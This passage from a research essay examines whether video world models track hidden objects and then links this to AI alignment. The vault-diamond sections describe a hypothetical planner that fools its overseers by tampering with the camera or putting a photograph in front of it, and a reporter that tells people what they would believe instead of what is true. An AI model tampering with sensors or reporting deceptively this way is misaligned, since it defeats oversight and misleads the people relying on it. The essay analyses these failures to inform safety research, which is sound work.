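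PWM-WROP ranked first in the family where a screen passes in front of still objects, third in the other two permanence families, and eighth for collisions. Each ranking rests on only 36 to 96 comparisons among fourteen models, so the exact places mean little, but the pattern is consistent with training that helped more with occlusion than with contact.

### Storing the scene outside the picture

Training alone cannot enable a model to recover an object that disappeared before the model's window of frames began. A separate memory can, but it must also be updated if the object moves while hidden. VMem's stored views and GEN3C's 3D record both describe the scene as it was before the object was hidden, so they can restore a parked car but can't track a moving one.

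*World Observer* (2026) sorts other attempts by how they account for the time an object is out of view. HyDRA adds an internal memory designed for moving scenes, and LiveWorld explicitly extrapolates the state of objects that are out of view. Both methods infer what happened from earlier observations, which becomes less reliable the longer the object is away. HyDRA scored poorly on the state of returning objects in WRBench, so a memory designed for moving scenes doesn't necessarily keep the state of hidden objects up to date.

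The paper's own model keeps generating the part of the world that the camera doesn't show. It produces two videos at once, the ordinary camera view and a lower-resolution 360-degree panorama of the surroundings. A dog that walks out of the camera view keeps walking in the panorama. The network processes both videos together and marks which frames belong to the same moment, so when the camera turns back, the model can draw the dog where the panorama has it. Four sharp stills from the start of the scene supply details that the panorama is too coarse to preserve.

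The paper distinguishes four ways in which an object can go wrong when the camera turns away:

- Frame-locked: the object moves with the camera and never leaves the picture.
- Lost: it leaves and doesn't come back.
- Frozen: it comes back close to where it was last visible, as if no time had passed.
- Impostor: it comes back in a plausible state that doesn't follow from what it was doing.

To measure these failures without using a language model, the team outlined each object, estimated its depth and calculated its position in 3D. One score records how often objects leave and return as they should. For those that return, a second score compares their hidden movement with the correct movement, and a third compares it with their movement before they left. The table shows the results on 100 synthetic scenes when the team removed or added parts of the model. Higher is better in every column.

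| Version | Leaves and returns | Matches correct movement | Matches earlier movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a camera path | 0.070 | 0.332 | 0.414 |
| Camera view only | 0.674 | 0.387 | 0.430 |
| Panorama only | 0.554 | 0.471 | 0.499 |
| Camera view and one panorama | 0.580 | 0.531 | 0.526 |
| Camera view and two panoramas | 0.722 | 0.528 | 0.457 |

Without a panorama, the model brings objects back more often, but their movement is less accurate. WRBench likewise found that bringing an object back does not mean bringing it back in the right state. Generating the panorama alone raises the movement score from 0.387 to 0.471, and generating both videos raises it to 0.531, so the panorama accounts for most of the improvement.

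The text prompts in this test describe the hidden movement, so a high score doesn't prove that the model inferred it. All the versions had the same prompts, though, so the text can't explain why the panorama helps. The model generates each 77-frame test clip in one piece. The team chose this length so that no failure could be due to missing frames, but this means the scores don't show how well the panorama preserves a scene over longer videos.

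The method mostly avoids hidden state rather than tracking it, because the dog is always in view of at least one camera. It needs a starting panorama of the surroundings, and someone has to place the panoramas so that they cover the relevant parts of the scene. A second panorama behind a wall can follow a car that the wall hides. No outside view can show a coin in a closed fist or a ball in a moving box, so for these the model would again depend on its learned predictions.

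An explicit record like ADEPT's can hold a fact that no camera shows, as the separate program did in the test with the locked chest. But it can store only the properties its designers included. ADEPT has entries for an object's position and speed but not for the water level in a cup, so it couldn't represent a cup that keeps filling behind a cereal box.

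## When does a pass show that a model tracks hidden state?

ADEPT's designers gave it a list of objects. A network that only learns to predict frames has no such list, but it can't predict every future frame correctly without keeping track of what the present frame doesn't show. A critic can argue that such a network merely continues the visible pattern, however well it scores, but continuing the pattern sometimes requires tracking hidden objects.

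### Why a perfect predictor has to track the ball

Two video clips can end on the same view of a screen even though a ball rolled behind it in only one of them. The next frame is the same in both, but the frame 3 seconds later differs because the ball has come out. If a model's internal state is identical for the two clips, its predictions for that later frame are identical too, so at least one of them is wrong. To predict as well as possible, a model needs different internal states for any two pasts that lead to different futures. Such a model's state has to reflect the ball's speed as well as its existence, since the speed determines when the ball comes out. Predictive state representations, an approach from reinforcement learning, go further and define a system's state as a set of predictions about future observations.

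Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, apply this argument to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One of their examples is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Suppose an observer who knows the pattern starts reading somewhere in the middle:

- After "01", the next symbol must be the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely.
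- After "10", the observer can't tell which of two places in the pattern comes next. Here too, 0 and 1 are equally likely.

The prediction for the next symbol is the same in both cases, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. An observer who remembered only the prediction for the next symbol could not tell the two cases apart, just as a model that remembered only the next frame would lose track of the ball.

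The ideal observer's belief is a list $\eta$ of probabilities, one for each hidden state of the source. After symbol $x$ it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This does the same job as the two belief equations in the first section.

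Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from sources like this, then used a linear probe to look for the ideal beliefs in the networks' activations. For a source with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the probe recovered that fractal from 64 activations. The probe did not recover it when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

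A second source emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states correlated much more closely with distances between ideal beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) than with distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network kept information that is useful only for predicting later symbols. The probe could recover these beliefs only from all layers together, so a probe on a single layer of a video model could miss a hidden object that the model represents.

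In a simulation in *Deep Tracking* (2016), a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, learned to follow moving objects through long periods of complete occlusion without being programmed to. It learned the shapes of visible objects first and tracking through occlusion last.

### Where the argument stops

The argument applies to the best possible predictor, and real models fall short of that. The underlying theorem covers only recurrent networks. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that it extends to transformers, and their results support this for sources with three to five hidden states. They expect that a complete belief about something as complex as a board game would need more numbers than the network can hold, so the network would have to compress it and might drop some hidden facts. They didn't test whether their networks update beliefs by anything like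 the equation above.

Remembering a hidden ball also does little to reduce a video model's training loss. If half of all closed boxes contain a ball, an otherwise ideal predictor that forgot which ones did would give each outcome 50%, and its average loss at the reveal would rise by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Xie and Alanwar measured an average loss of about 5.5 per token when they ran Cosmos on natural video, and about one second of video in their clips takes up 256 tokens. The total loss for that second is roughly 1,400, so remembering the ball would reduce it by about 0.05%. Much of that total is unavoidable, but small improvements in predicting textures or visible motion could still reduce it more than remembering the ball would.

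Masked prediction weakens the argument further, because even a perfect predictor can fill the gap without remembering anything if the visible surroundings and later frames determine what belongs there.

Training also doesn't reward a model for remembering facts that don't affect the rest of the training clip. If a clip ends before a closed fist opens, the frames are the same whether or not the fist holds a coin, so a perfect predictor doesn't need to distinguish the two cases. Cosmos was trained on clips that last 4.4 seconds at the frame rate of these tests, so it gained nothing from remembering an object that would have reappeared after 5 seconds.

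V-JEPA predicts features that its own encoder produces, so it can also reach a low loss without retaining every property of a hidden object. If those features leave out a ball's colour, losing the colour while the ball is hidden doesn't increase the loss.

A model trained only to predict frames can learn to track hidden objects, but it may do so only for some objects, for a limited time and in some scenes. A benchmark score is useful only if it reflects these limits.

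### Better IntPhys scores without better tracking

Xie and Alanwar took several versions of the ViT-H model that they had already tested with their belief probe and ran them on the 360 public IntPhys pairs. They scored each version in two ways, once using two frames of context and once using the smallest surprise across several context lengths. The first two columns of results show the percentage of pairs classified correctly, and the last two show P(present) from the belief probe.

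| Further training of ViT-H | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, smallest surprise | Moving ball, 1.07 s | Ball in closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 84.2 | 70.0 | 0.03 | at most 0.17 |
| Boxes | 93.3 | 91.4 | – | 1.00 |
| Normal motion, no masks over boxes | 94.3 | 93.3 | 0.88 | at most 0.30 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 | 90.6 | 0.18 | at most 0.30 |
| Random positions in every frame | 88.7 | 91.0 | 0.58 | at most 0.30 |

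Training with masks over the boxes raised the IntPhys score by 9 points, and the predictor learned to predict the ball in the box. Training on the same kind of scenes without those masks raised the score just as much, but that predictor still failed to predict the ball there, so the higher score alone does not show this ability.

Even training on objects that jumped to a random position in every frame raised the score by 4.5 points with two frames of context (95% interval 0.6 to 8.8). These scenes have no continuous motion to follow, so Xie and Alanwar attribute this part of the gain to familiarity with rendered scenes. Training on objects that stayed still raised the score by another 5.1 points (1.9 to 8.4), and training on normal motion gave no reliable further gain.

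The smallest-surprise rule gives a different order, with normal motion first by 2 to 3 points and the other two tied. The belief probe gives a third order, because the predictor trained on motionless scenes is the worst of the three at keeping track of a moving ball. Xie and Alanwar suggest that random positions might lower the two-frame score because a model that has seen objects jump in every frame may be less surprised when one jumps in a test video.

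The smaller ViT-L shows the same disagreement between scoring rules. After training with a mixture of masks, it kept a stationary ball and a ball in a box almost perfectly, but its score under the two-frame rule fell from 61.4% to 53.1%. Its score under the other rule rose from 45.0% to 63.1%, so a researcher could report either an improvement or a decline from the same weights.

The comparison between the two rules has a serious weakness, which Xie and Alanwar acknowledge. They couldn't reproduce the published scores for the smallest-surprise rule. Their version gives the released ViT-H 70.0%, while other researchers report 87% to 98% for V-JEPA models. Garrido and colleagues also varied the window size and frame rate, which Xie and Alanwar did not. So the changes in order may come from Xie and Alanwar's implementation rather than from IntPhys. The two-frame results don't depend on the smallest-surprise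 rule, and they are enough to show that a higher IntPhys score can come from training that doesn't improve tracking.

The scoring itself explains part of the disagreement. Let $\hat{z}_b$ be the prediction for the hidden region after a ball went in, and $\hat{z}_n$ the prediction when there was no ball. If a tester adds up the errors over all four combinations of opening and ending, the model passes when

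$$\lVert \hat{z}_b - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1 + \lVert \hat{z}_n - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 < \lVert \hat{z}_b - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 + \lVert \hat{z}_n - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1$$

Rearranging this and dividing by the distance between the two worlds gives $e_b > e_n$, where $e$ is the signed distance from the belief probe. For the released ViT-H, 0.27 seconds after a moving ball disappears, the averages are $e_b = -0.030$ and $e_n = -0.094$. On average, the model would therefore pass the four-way test while P(present) is 0.00.

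The four-way test only requires the prediction to be more like a ball when there was one than when there wasn't. P(present) requires it to be closer to a ball than to an empty row, so a model with a faint trace of the ball can do very well on the first measure and fail the second completely. This can't be the whole explanation, because Xie and Alanwar scored IntPhys pair by pair instead of adding up the errors.

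### A habit of persistence or a belief that changes

A predictor could also pass the belief probe by always predicting that a hidden object is still in its hiding place. This is correct as long as nothing interferes, but a belief should change when later evidence contradicts it.

The box-trained predictor uses evidence from before the object is hidden, since it predicts an empty box if the ball missed the box or left the frame. To test whether it also uses later evidence, Xie and Alanwar again left the ball's row visible in the last four frames, but this time the row was empty.

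The predictors responded very differently:

- After training on natural video with masks that start partway through the clip, P(present) was 0.05 at 0.8 seconds. Without the reveal, it was 0.63 at that point.
- After training with boxes, P(present) stayed between 0.65 and 1.00 until 1.6 seconds, although the reveal showed no ball.
- After training on real hands, P(present) stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for the whole gap.

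When no ball had ever been visible, the last two predictors had a P(present) of 0.32 at the start and at most 0.02 afterwards, so they weren't predicting a ball everywhere. Xie and Alanwar conclude that the box training gave the predictor a fixed assumption that the empty row didn't change.

For the box-trained predictor, this conclusion may be too strong. The row becomes visible again after 3.2 seconds, and its being empty shows that the ball has gone, but not when it went. If the ball was equally likely to vanish at any moment in the gap, the chance that it was still there at time $t$ is

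$$P(\text{present at } t \mid \text{row empty at } 3.2\text{ s}) = 1 - \frac{t}{3.2}$$

which is 75% at 0.8 seconds, 50% at 1.6 seconds and 8% at the last hidden step. On this assumption, an ideal observer would also favour "present" until 1.6 seconds. The predictor trained on natural video would be giving up the ball too early, perhaps because it copies the empty row backwards from the reveal. The hand-trained predictor's result is the clearest failure, because it still places a ball in the row a quarter of a second before the row appears empty.

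A better test would show the box being opened halfway through the clip, revealing that it is empty, then closed and opened again at the end. A model that has only learned that hidden objects persist would predict the ball at the second opening, while a model that updates its hidden state after the first opening would not. The tester could compare this with a clip in which the first opening shows the ball.

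### Which control excludes which explanation?

A model can pass a hidden-object test for many reasons other than tracking the object, and each reason needs its own control. The table lists the main reasons, each with a control and a result that shows why that control matters.

| Rival explanation | Control | What the control revealed |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies the last view | Keep the object moving while hidden, and score a frozen copy of the last view on the same clips | A frozen copy beats the released V-JEPA 2 on a stationary ball |
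| The model reacts to motion energy, the amount of movement in the picture | Score a simple measure of movement on the same clips | V-JEPA 2's surprise matched the key moments of magic tricks no better than movement did |
| Training made the model familiar with the renderer | Train on the same renderer with objects in random positions, or test on another renderer | Training on random positions also makes the predictor keep a stationary ball |
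| The model expects a ball somewhere in the scene | Let the ball leave the frame just as the box closes | Cosmos's apparent memory for a ball in a moving box disappears |
| The score leans towards "present" | Hide the same region in a scene that never had a ball | ViT-H's P(present) for a moving ball starts at 0.92, but at 0.30 with no ball |
| One ending is easier to predict | Cross every opening with every ending | V-JEPA 2 had a higher error for a sphere that stopped, even when stopping was correct |
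| The clips contain a clue that needs no learning | Score untrained networks | Some untrained networks score above 50% on GRASP |
| The model learned that whatever was visible comes back | Remove the object in plain view before hiding its place | A predictor trained on hands predicted the removed coin every time |

It is hard to rule out that a model passed by copying the last view of an object, because that view is so often still correct. When Lu and colleagues tested generators with a cup that somebody knocks over out of view, InSpatio showed the cup upright when it came back into view. If nobody had touched the cup, the same behaviour would have looked like perfect memory.

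*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) shows how to make copying useless with a simulated air hockey task. A robot defends a goal but stops receiving the puck's position before the puck arrives. The shots come in pairs. The two shots in a pair approach along different paths, are within 8.1 mm of each other when the position cuts out, and then head for opposite sides of the goal. From then on, the robot receives identical observations for both shots, and the last visible position barely helps to tell them apart.

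Standing still in the centre of the goal conceded 209 shots, and doing nothing conceded 208. A controller that received the puck's true position saved 214. To do well, a robot without that information has to remember how the puck was moving. A tester could build video clips in the same way, with balls that disappear at the same point but at different speeds.

### Changing the hidden fact inside the model

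All of these controls change the clip. An experimenter can also keep the clip the same and change the model's features while the model runs, for example by replacing the features of a box that holds a ball with those of an empty box.

The outcome has to be the model's later prediction and not the verdict of a probe. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Nahid Alam trained a probe to tell possible from impossible IntPhys clips and then pushed VideoMAE's features along the probe's own weight vector $w$. For features $h$, a push of size $a$ changes the probe's score to

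$$w \cdot \left(h + a\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + a \lVert w \rVert$$

so a large enough push will change the verdict on any clip. With $a = 5$ the probe called every test clip impossible, and with $a = -5$ it called every one possible. Alam also found that changes after layer 5 had no effect, and took this as a sign that the relevant physics is located at or before that layer. But the probe read its features at layer 5, and changes to later layers can't reach an earlier one. The experiment didn't measure whether VideoMAE's reconstruction of the video changed.

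*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) uses a better outcome measure, the generated video. The researchers chose random seeds for which a diffusion generator produced a ball rolling left, then reran those seeds while pushing the activations towards "right" in the early, noisy steps. The seeds were the same, so any ball that now rolled right had changed direction because of the push. In every generator they tried, this worked much more often than the control, and more often than asking for the direction in the prompt. The ball is visible throughout, so this isn't evidence about permanence, but it shows that such experiments can work on video generators.

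The closest experiment on hidden objects seems to be by Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*. They trained three kinds of small model on lists of object positions instead of video. Each model received eight time steps and predicted the next eight. They then trained a linear classifier to sort the model's internal states into ordinary motion, contact and object permanence. Finally, they removed the direction the classifier used for permanence and measured how much worse the model predicted the positions of hidden objects.

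Removing the permanence direction raised the error in all nine cases (three kinds of model, each trained three times), by 0.0071 on average. Removing a random direction of matched size raised it more, by about 0.0085. So the models' predictions are sensitive to changes in their internal state, but not especially to the permanence direction. For contact between objects, removing the chosen direction raised the error more than any of the controls did.

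Even a positive result from this experiment is hard to interpret. The models' ordinary error on test clips was only 0.0001 to 0.00025, so the changes may have pushed them into states that never occur in normal use. The classifier learned to recognise a type of event, so its direction may encode that something is hidden but not what or where it is. The eight predicted steps also end before any hidden object reappears. Liu and Chen therefore don't claim to have found a separate mechanism for permanence.

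A stronger experiment would check whether the model continues correctly from the edited fact. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this with a symbolic task in which each state has a visible part and a hidden bit. The researchers change only the hidden bit. The task's rules and the next move determine what should follow, so the researchers can check whether the model updates the edited state correctly.

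A video version could use three cups with a ball under the left one. The researcher would edit the model's features to put the ball under the middle cup, leaving the frames unchanged. The next frames would show someone swapping the middle and right cups. If the features record where the ball is, the model should predict it under the right cup. Random damage to the features would not produce this result, nor would an edit that only made a ball more likely somewhere in the picture.

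The edit would probably have to replace the features of whole regions with features from a matching clip, because a ball's position may be spread over many dimensions, as *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports for motion direction. The box-trained version of V-JEPA 2 would be a better first choice than the released one, whose predictor barely responds to what went into a box. The box-trained version's P(present) changes from 0.00 to 1.00 depending on whether the ball went in, so an edit could have a large effect on it.

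## What does this imply for pointing a goal at a real object?

Suppose a robot has to keep a diamond safe, and the diamond is in a closed box for most of the day. While the box is closed, the current frame doesn't show the diamond, so a planner can only evaluate the goal through its model of the scene. A pointer is whatever links a goal to one particular thing in that model. If the model stops representing the diamond when the lid closes, the pointer no longer refers to anything.

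### Values depend on things that people infer

The same difficulty arises with human values. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI system that learns someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one world a genocide is under way, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as the others. If a few pictures from other worlds show mass graves on the news, the person ranks those worlds low. The system may then infer that people mainly want mass killings kept out of the news.

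The person cares about what happens, including things they will never find out. But their values also don't apply directly to the physical world in full detail. They apply to things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which a person infers from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such things latent variables, meaning quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them. If $Z$ stands for the latent variables in a person's model and $u$ for how much they value each possibility, an ideally rational person picks the action $a$ that maximises

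$$E[u(Z) \mid a]$$

where the expectation comes from the person's own model. An AI system that helps this person has a different model, with different variables. The pointers problem is to find out which functions of which variables, in the world or in the AI's model, correspond to $Z$, and what it means for them to correspond. Sometimes nothing does. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, and no better model of the world will contain a variable for it.

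Watching what people do doesn't solve the problem either. People act on their estimates of $Z$, so their behavior doesn't show how they would value the cases where those estimates are wrong.

Pointing a goal at a diamond should be one of the easier cases, because the person and the model can both represent where a solid object is. If a pointer fails for a diamond, it is unlikely to work for happiness.

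### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It chooses what to do in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. Another model, trained on people's judgments, rates how good the predicted video looks.
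3. A search compares many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video gets a high rating.

Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a follow-up, gives the example of placing a screen that displays a diamond in front of the camera.

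Christiano and colleagues consider training a reporter, an extra network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can provide reliable answers only for simple cases, where they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would fit those answers equally well:

- The direct translator works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault.
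- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The two differ only in cases where the video would fool a person, and the training set leaves those cases out. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the other does, because it reproduces the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since it could not otherwise predict what the camera shows afterwards. This argument is weaker for the diamond. If a photograph permanently covers the lens, the diamond no longer affects the frames, so even a perfect predictor doesn't need to track it. A reporter could still extract from the predictor the fact that the video doesn't show the room, which is enough to reject the plan. But the predictor might contain no information about where the diamond is.

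### A closed box or a photograph

Suppose the planner has only two options. It can close the diamond in a box and guard the box, which hides the diamond from the camera but leaves it there with probability 0.95. Or it can put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, which then always shows a diamond, though the real one is still there with probability only 0.10. The table gives the probability that each option achieves each of two goals.

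| Act | The diamond is present | The camera shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the closed box | 0.95 | 0 |
| Put up the photograph | 0.10 | 1 |

The box scores higher under the first goal and the photograph scores higher under the second. Before anyone closes a box or touches the camera, the diamond is visible and both goals give the same score, so ordinary footage of the vault can't show which goal a planner has.

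Mixing the goals doesn't help much. If the planner gives weight $w$ to the diamond's presence and $1-w$ to the camera's view, it prefers the box only when

$$0.95w > 0.10w + (1 - w)$$

which requires $w$ to be above about 0.54. A planner that puts half of the weight on the real diamond would still choose the photograph.

To use the first goal, the planner needs a model that distinguishes a box with a diamond inside from an empty one. Suppose the model's internal state $s$ is the same after someone puts the diamond in the box as after someone takes it out and closes the lid. Then $g(s)$ is also the same for every function $g$, so no goal the planner computes from $s$ can depend on whether the diamond is there, however carefully its designers word it.

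If the designers instead computed the goal from a stored recording, the part of the system that scores the goal would have to track the diamond to work out whether it is still in the box. The hidden variable would then be in that part of the system.

The planner's choice also depends on where in the model the designers attach the goal. A planner has to score predicted futures, so it would use the predictor's output. When Xie and Alanwar's classifier for V-JEPA 2's encoder features was applied to that output, it almost never detected a boxed ball, so a planner with that classifier as its goal would treat the guarded box as empty. With their classifier for the predictor's output, it might choose correctly, at least in scenes like those in training.

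### Other variables that persist in the box

A variable that seems to represent the hidden diamond may instead represent something that usually accompanies it. The table compares four possible variables and shows whether each would be "on" at the end of each case. In every case, the model's camera shows everything that happens, and the box is closed at the end.

| What happens | This diamond is in the box | Whatever goes in stays in | Some diamond is in the box | The owner believes this diamond is in the box |
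|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | on | on | on | on |
| A thief takes the diamond while the owner watches | off | on | off | off |
| A thief swaps it for another diamond while the owner watches | off | on | on | off |
| A thief takes it while the owner is away | off | on | off | on |

If nothing disturbs the box, a permanence test covers only the first row, where all four variables agree. The second row identifies a belief that doesn't respond to evidence, like the one the box-trained predictor may have learned. The other two rows need different experiments, and psychologists have designed versions of both for infants.

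### This diamond or some diamond

Whether the third row counts as a theft depends on the goal. A dealer may not care which of two equal stones is in the box, but the owner of a family ring does. *Cognitive Metaphysics* (2018) describes an experiment in which children aged 3 to 6 brought their favourite toy animal to a laboratory and watched a "duplication machine" appear to copy it. Most chose the toy they thought was the original, and some refused to let their toy go into the machine.

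Pointing a goal at a real object requires two abilities that Moore and Meltzoff (2009) distinguish in *Numerical Identity and the Development of Object Permanence*. One is individuation, or working out how many objects are involved in an event. The other is recognising an object as the same one that was there before. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, tested which information infants use to individuate objects.

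In their first experiment, 10-month-olds watched two screens with a gap between them. A toy came out at the left and went back, and then an identical toy did the same at the right. Nothing crossed the gap, so there had to be two toys. When the experimenter removed the screens, the infants looked at one toy for an average of 9.3 seconds and at two toys for 7.5 seconds. In earlier trials with no such clue, they had looked slightly longer at two. Since the toys were identical, the infants must have used the break in the path to work out that there were two.

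Xu and Carey then used a single wide screen and two different toys. A duck came out on one side and went back, then a ball came out on the other side, and the infants never saw them together. An adult would conclude that there are two objects because the toys look different. Other infants saw both toys at once before the sequence began, so they had seen directly that there were two. The table shows results from two later versions with familiar objects such as a bottle and a ball. The baseline is how long infants looked at one or two objects without having seen anything come out first. The last column shows how far their preference shifted from the baseline towards the single object.

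| Infants | Baseline: one / two (s) | Test: one / two (s) | Shift towards one (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, objects shown together first (12) | 7.2 / 9.7 | 7.7 / 7.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 months, never together (12) | 6.8 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 7.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 months, never together (16) | 6.6 / 9.1 | 6.9 / 10.7 | −1.3 |
| 12 months, never together (16) | 8.1 / 11.5 | 8.7 / 7.7 | 4.4 |

The 10-month-olds used the number of objects when they had seen both at once, but they did not use the difference between a bottle and a ball to infer a second object. They could see the difference, since in another experiment they took longer to lose interest in two alternating toys than in one repeated toy. By 12 months, infants made the inference.

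Xu and Carey are cautious about what the 10-month-olds lacked, because infants liked looking at two objects anyway, which could have hidden a weak expectation, and the experiments used only a few pairs of toys. *Why Not Just Features?* (2020) argues that infants could solve tasks like these by comparing features, without any grasp of an object's identity over time.

Comparing features and following a continuous path can each fail to keep a goal pointed at the right object. A system that relied on features alone would accept another diamond of the same cut, while one that relied on continuous paths would reject the replacement if it saw the swap happen. But Xu and Carey point out that continuous paths aren't enough either. When a car is crushed, the metal follows a continuous path throughout, but at some point there is no longer a car. Somebody could likewise grind the diamond to dust without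 taking anything out of the box.

Video models may well represent that there is a ball without representing which ball it is. Cosmos, for example, predicted a ball in Xie and Alanwar's moving box at least as strongly when the ball had rolled out of the frame as when it had gone into the box. A goal attached to that prediction wouldn't be about any particular ball. A good test for this would use identical objects, as Xu and Carey's first experiment did, so that only their paths could distinguish them.

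### The diamond or somebody's belief about it

A person's belief about an object also persists while the object is hidden. If the owner watches the diamond go into the box, a model could track either the diamond or where the owner would say it is. These agree until something happens to the diamond that the owner doesn't see. Christiano and colleagues describe the same error in a reporter they call the human simulator, which reports what a human would believe instead of what is there.

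To separate them, the model's camera must show the object moving while the observer can't see it. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, used this arrangement to test whether infants predict an action from the actor's belief. Infants watched an actor play with a toy slice of watermelon and put it in a green box. On two more trials, they saw her reach into that box again. Next came one of four events involving the green box and a yellow one, with an opening in the back wall that let the actor watch or not:

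- In the first, the actor watched the yellow box move a little, while the toy stayed where it was.
- In the second, she watched the toy move to the yellow box.
- In the third, the toy moved to the yellow box while the opening was shut.
- In the fourth, she watched the toy move to the yellow box, and it moved back after she had closed the opening.

Finally, she reached into one of the boxes and kept her hand there while the experimenters measured how long the infant looked.

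| Event | Toy is in | Actor believes it is in | Infants looked longer when she reached into |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | green | green | yellow |
| Second | yellow | yellow | green |
| Third | yellow | green | yellow |
| Fourth | green | yellow | green |

In every case, the infants looked longer when she reached into the box that she should have believed did not contain the toy. The effect was reliable across all 56 infants (F(1,48) = 31.24, p < 0.0001) and separately for true and false beliefs, though each of the eight groups had only seven infants. Together, the four events rule out several simple explanations, such as that the infants expected her to reach for the toy's actual location or to repeat her last reach.

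Onishi and Baillargeon's results don't exclude the possibility that infants use a simple rule, that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Onishi and Baillargeon prefer their own interpretation, partly because they had also found that infants can predict where an actor will search when she has to infer a toy's location. Ruffman and Perner (2005), in *Do infants really understand false belief?*, were more sceptical, and *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) lists several simpler explanations that researchers still defend. One is that infants "register" what another person has encountered without representing it as a belief.

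### Has the false-belief result held up?

The best-known failures to replicate concern a related task. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) explains that Onishi and Baillargeon's result prompted Southgate and colleagues to measure whether 25-month-olds look in advance at where a mistaken person will reach. The original study reported data from 20 infants, ten in each of two conditions. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed attempts to replicate it, the first with 48 children and the second, which was preregistered, with 78.

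*Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* (2024) describes other attempts in which only one of the two conditions replicated in children. Both must replicate to rule out correct guesses that don't involve the person's belief.

Anticipatory looking is a different measure, so these failures don't directly refute the looking-time result. Two later looking-time studies did find effects. *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2019) found that infants expected a person who was mistaken about a ball's location to search in the right place after someone told her where it was. But *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) replaced the actor with a new person who had not seen any of the earlier events. The 16-month-olds treated the newcomer as if she had the first actor's belief,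 so whatever these infants represented was not tied to one person.

By contrast, *Actions do not speak louder than words* (2020) describes the spoken version of the task, which children pass from about age 4, as highly replicable. So it is fairly clear that people come to represent false beliefs, but much less clear that 15-month-olds do.

This dispute matters less for testing a model than for psychology. Infants pass Onishi and Baillargeon's test by tracking the actor's belief about where the toy is, but a goal about the toy has to depend on where the toy actually is. A variable for where the actor last saw the toy is therefore as wrong for this goal as a variable for what she believes.

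There is also some evidence that where another person last saw an object can interfere with infants' own memory of where it is. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) measured how much infants' pupils widened when a hidden object reappeared after another person had missed its move. The 18-month-olds' pupils widened more when the object reappeared from a place where it could not have been. The 9-month-olds showed the opposite pattern, as if they remembered the object where the other person had last seen it. The effect at 18 months lasted under a second and disappeared in the average over the full 5 seconds.

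A researcher could adapt the four events to a video model by training a probe to read the toy's location from clips in which the actor's belief is true, then testing it on clips in which her belief is false. If the probe's answers follow her belief in the test clips, a goal attached through that probe would also be about her belief rather than the toy. The model might still have a separate variable for the toy, which the researcher could find by adding some false-belief clips to the probe's training. This is harder for the designers in the vault case, because they are the observers and may not know which of their own beliefs are false.

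### When do two models share a variable?

Even a model that tracks this diamond correctly may not represent it in a way that matches a person's idea of it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's latent variable must be a function of another's, if both make the same predictions. They split the observations into two parts. For a hidden object, $X_1$ could be the frames before the occlusion and $X_2$ the frames after it. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

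$$\text{mediation:}\quad P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\text{redundancy:}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

Mediation means that once you know $\Lambda$, the earlier frames give no further information about the later ones. In the redundancy condition, $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, so a small $\epsilon$ means either set of frames is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas as an example. A thermometer gives the same reading in one corner as in another, and once you know the temperature, observing the molecules in one corner doesn't help you predict those in the other.

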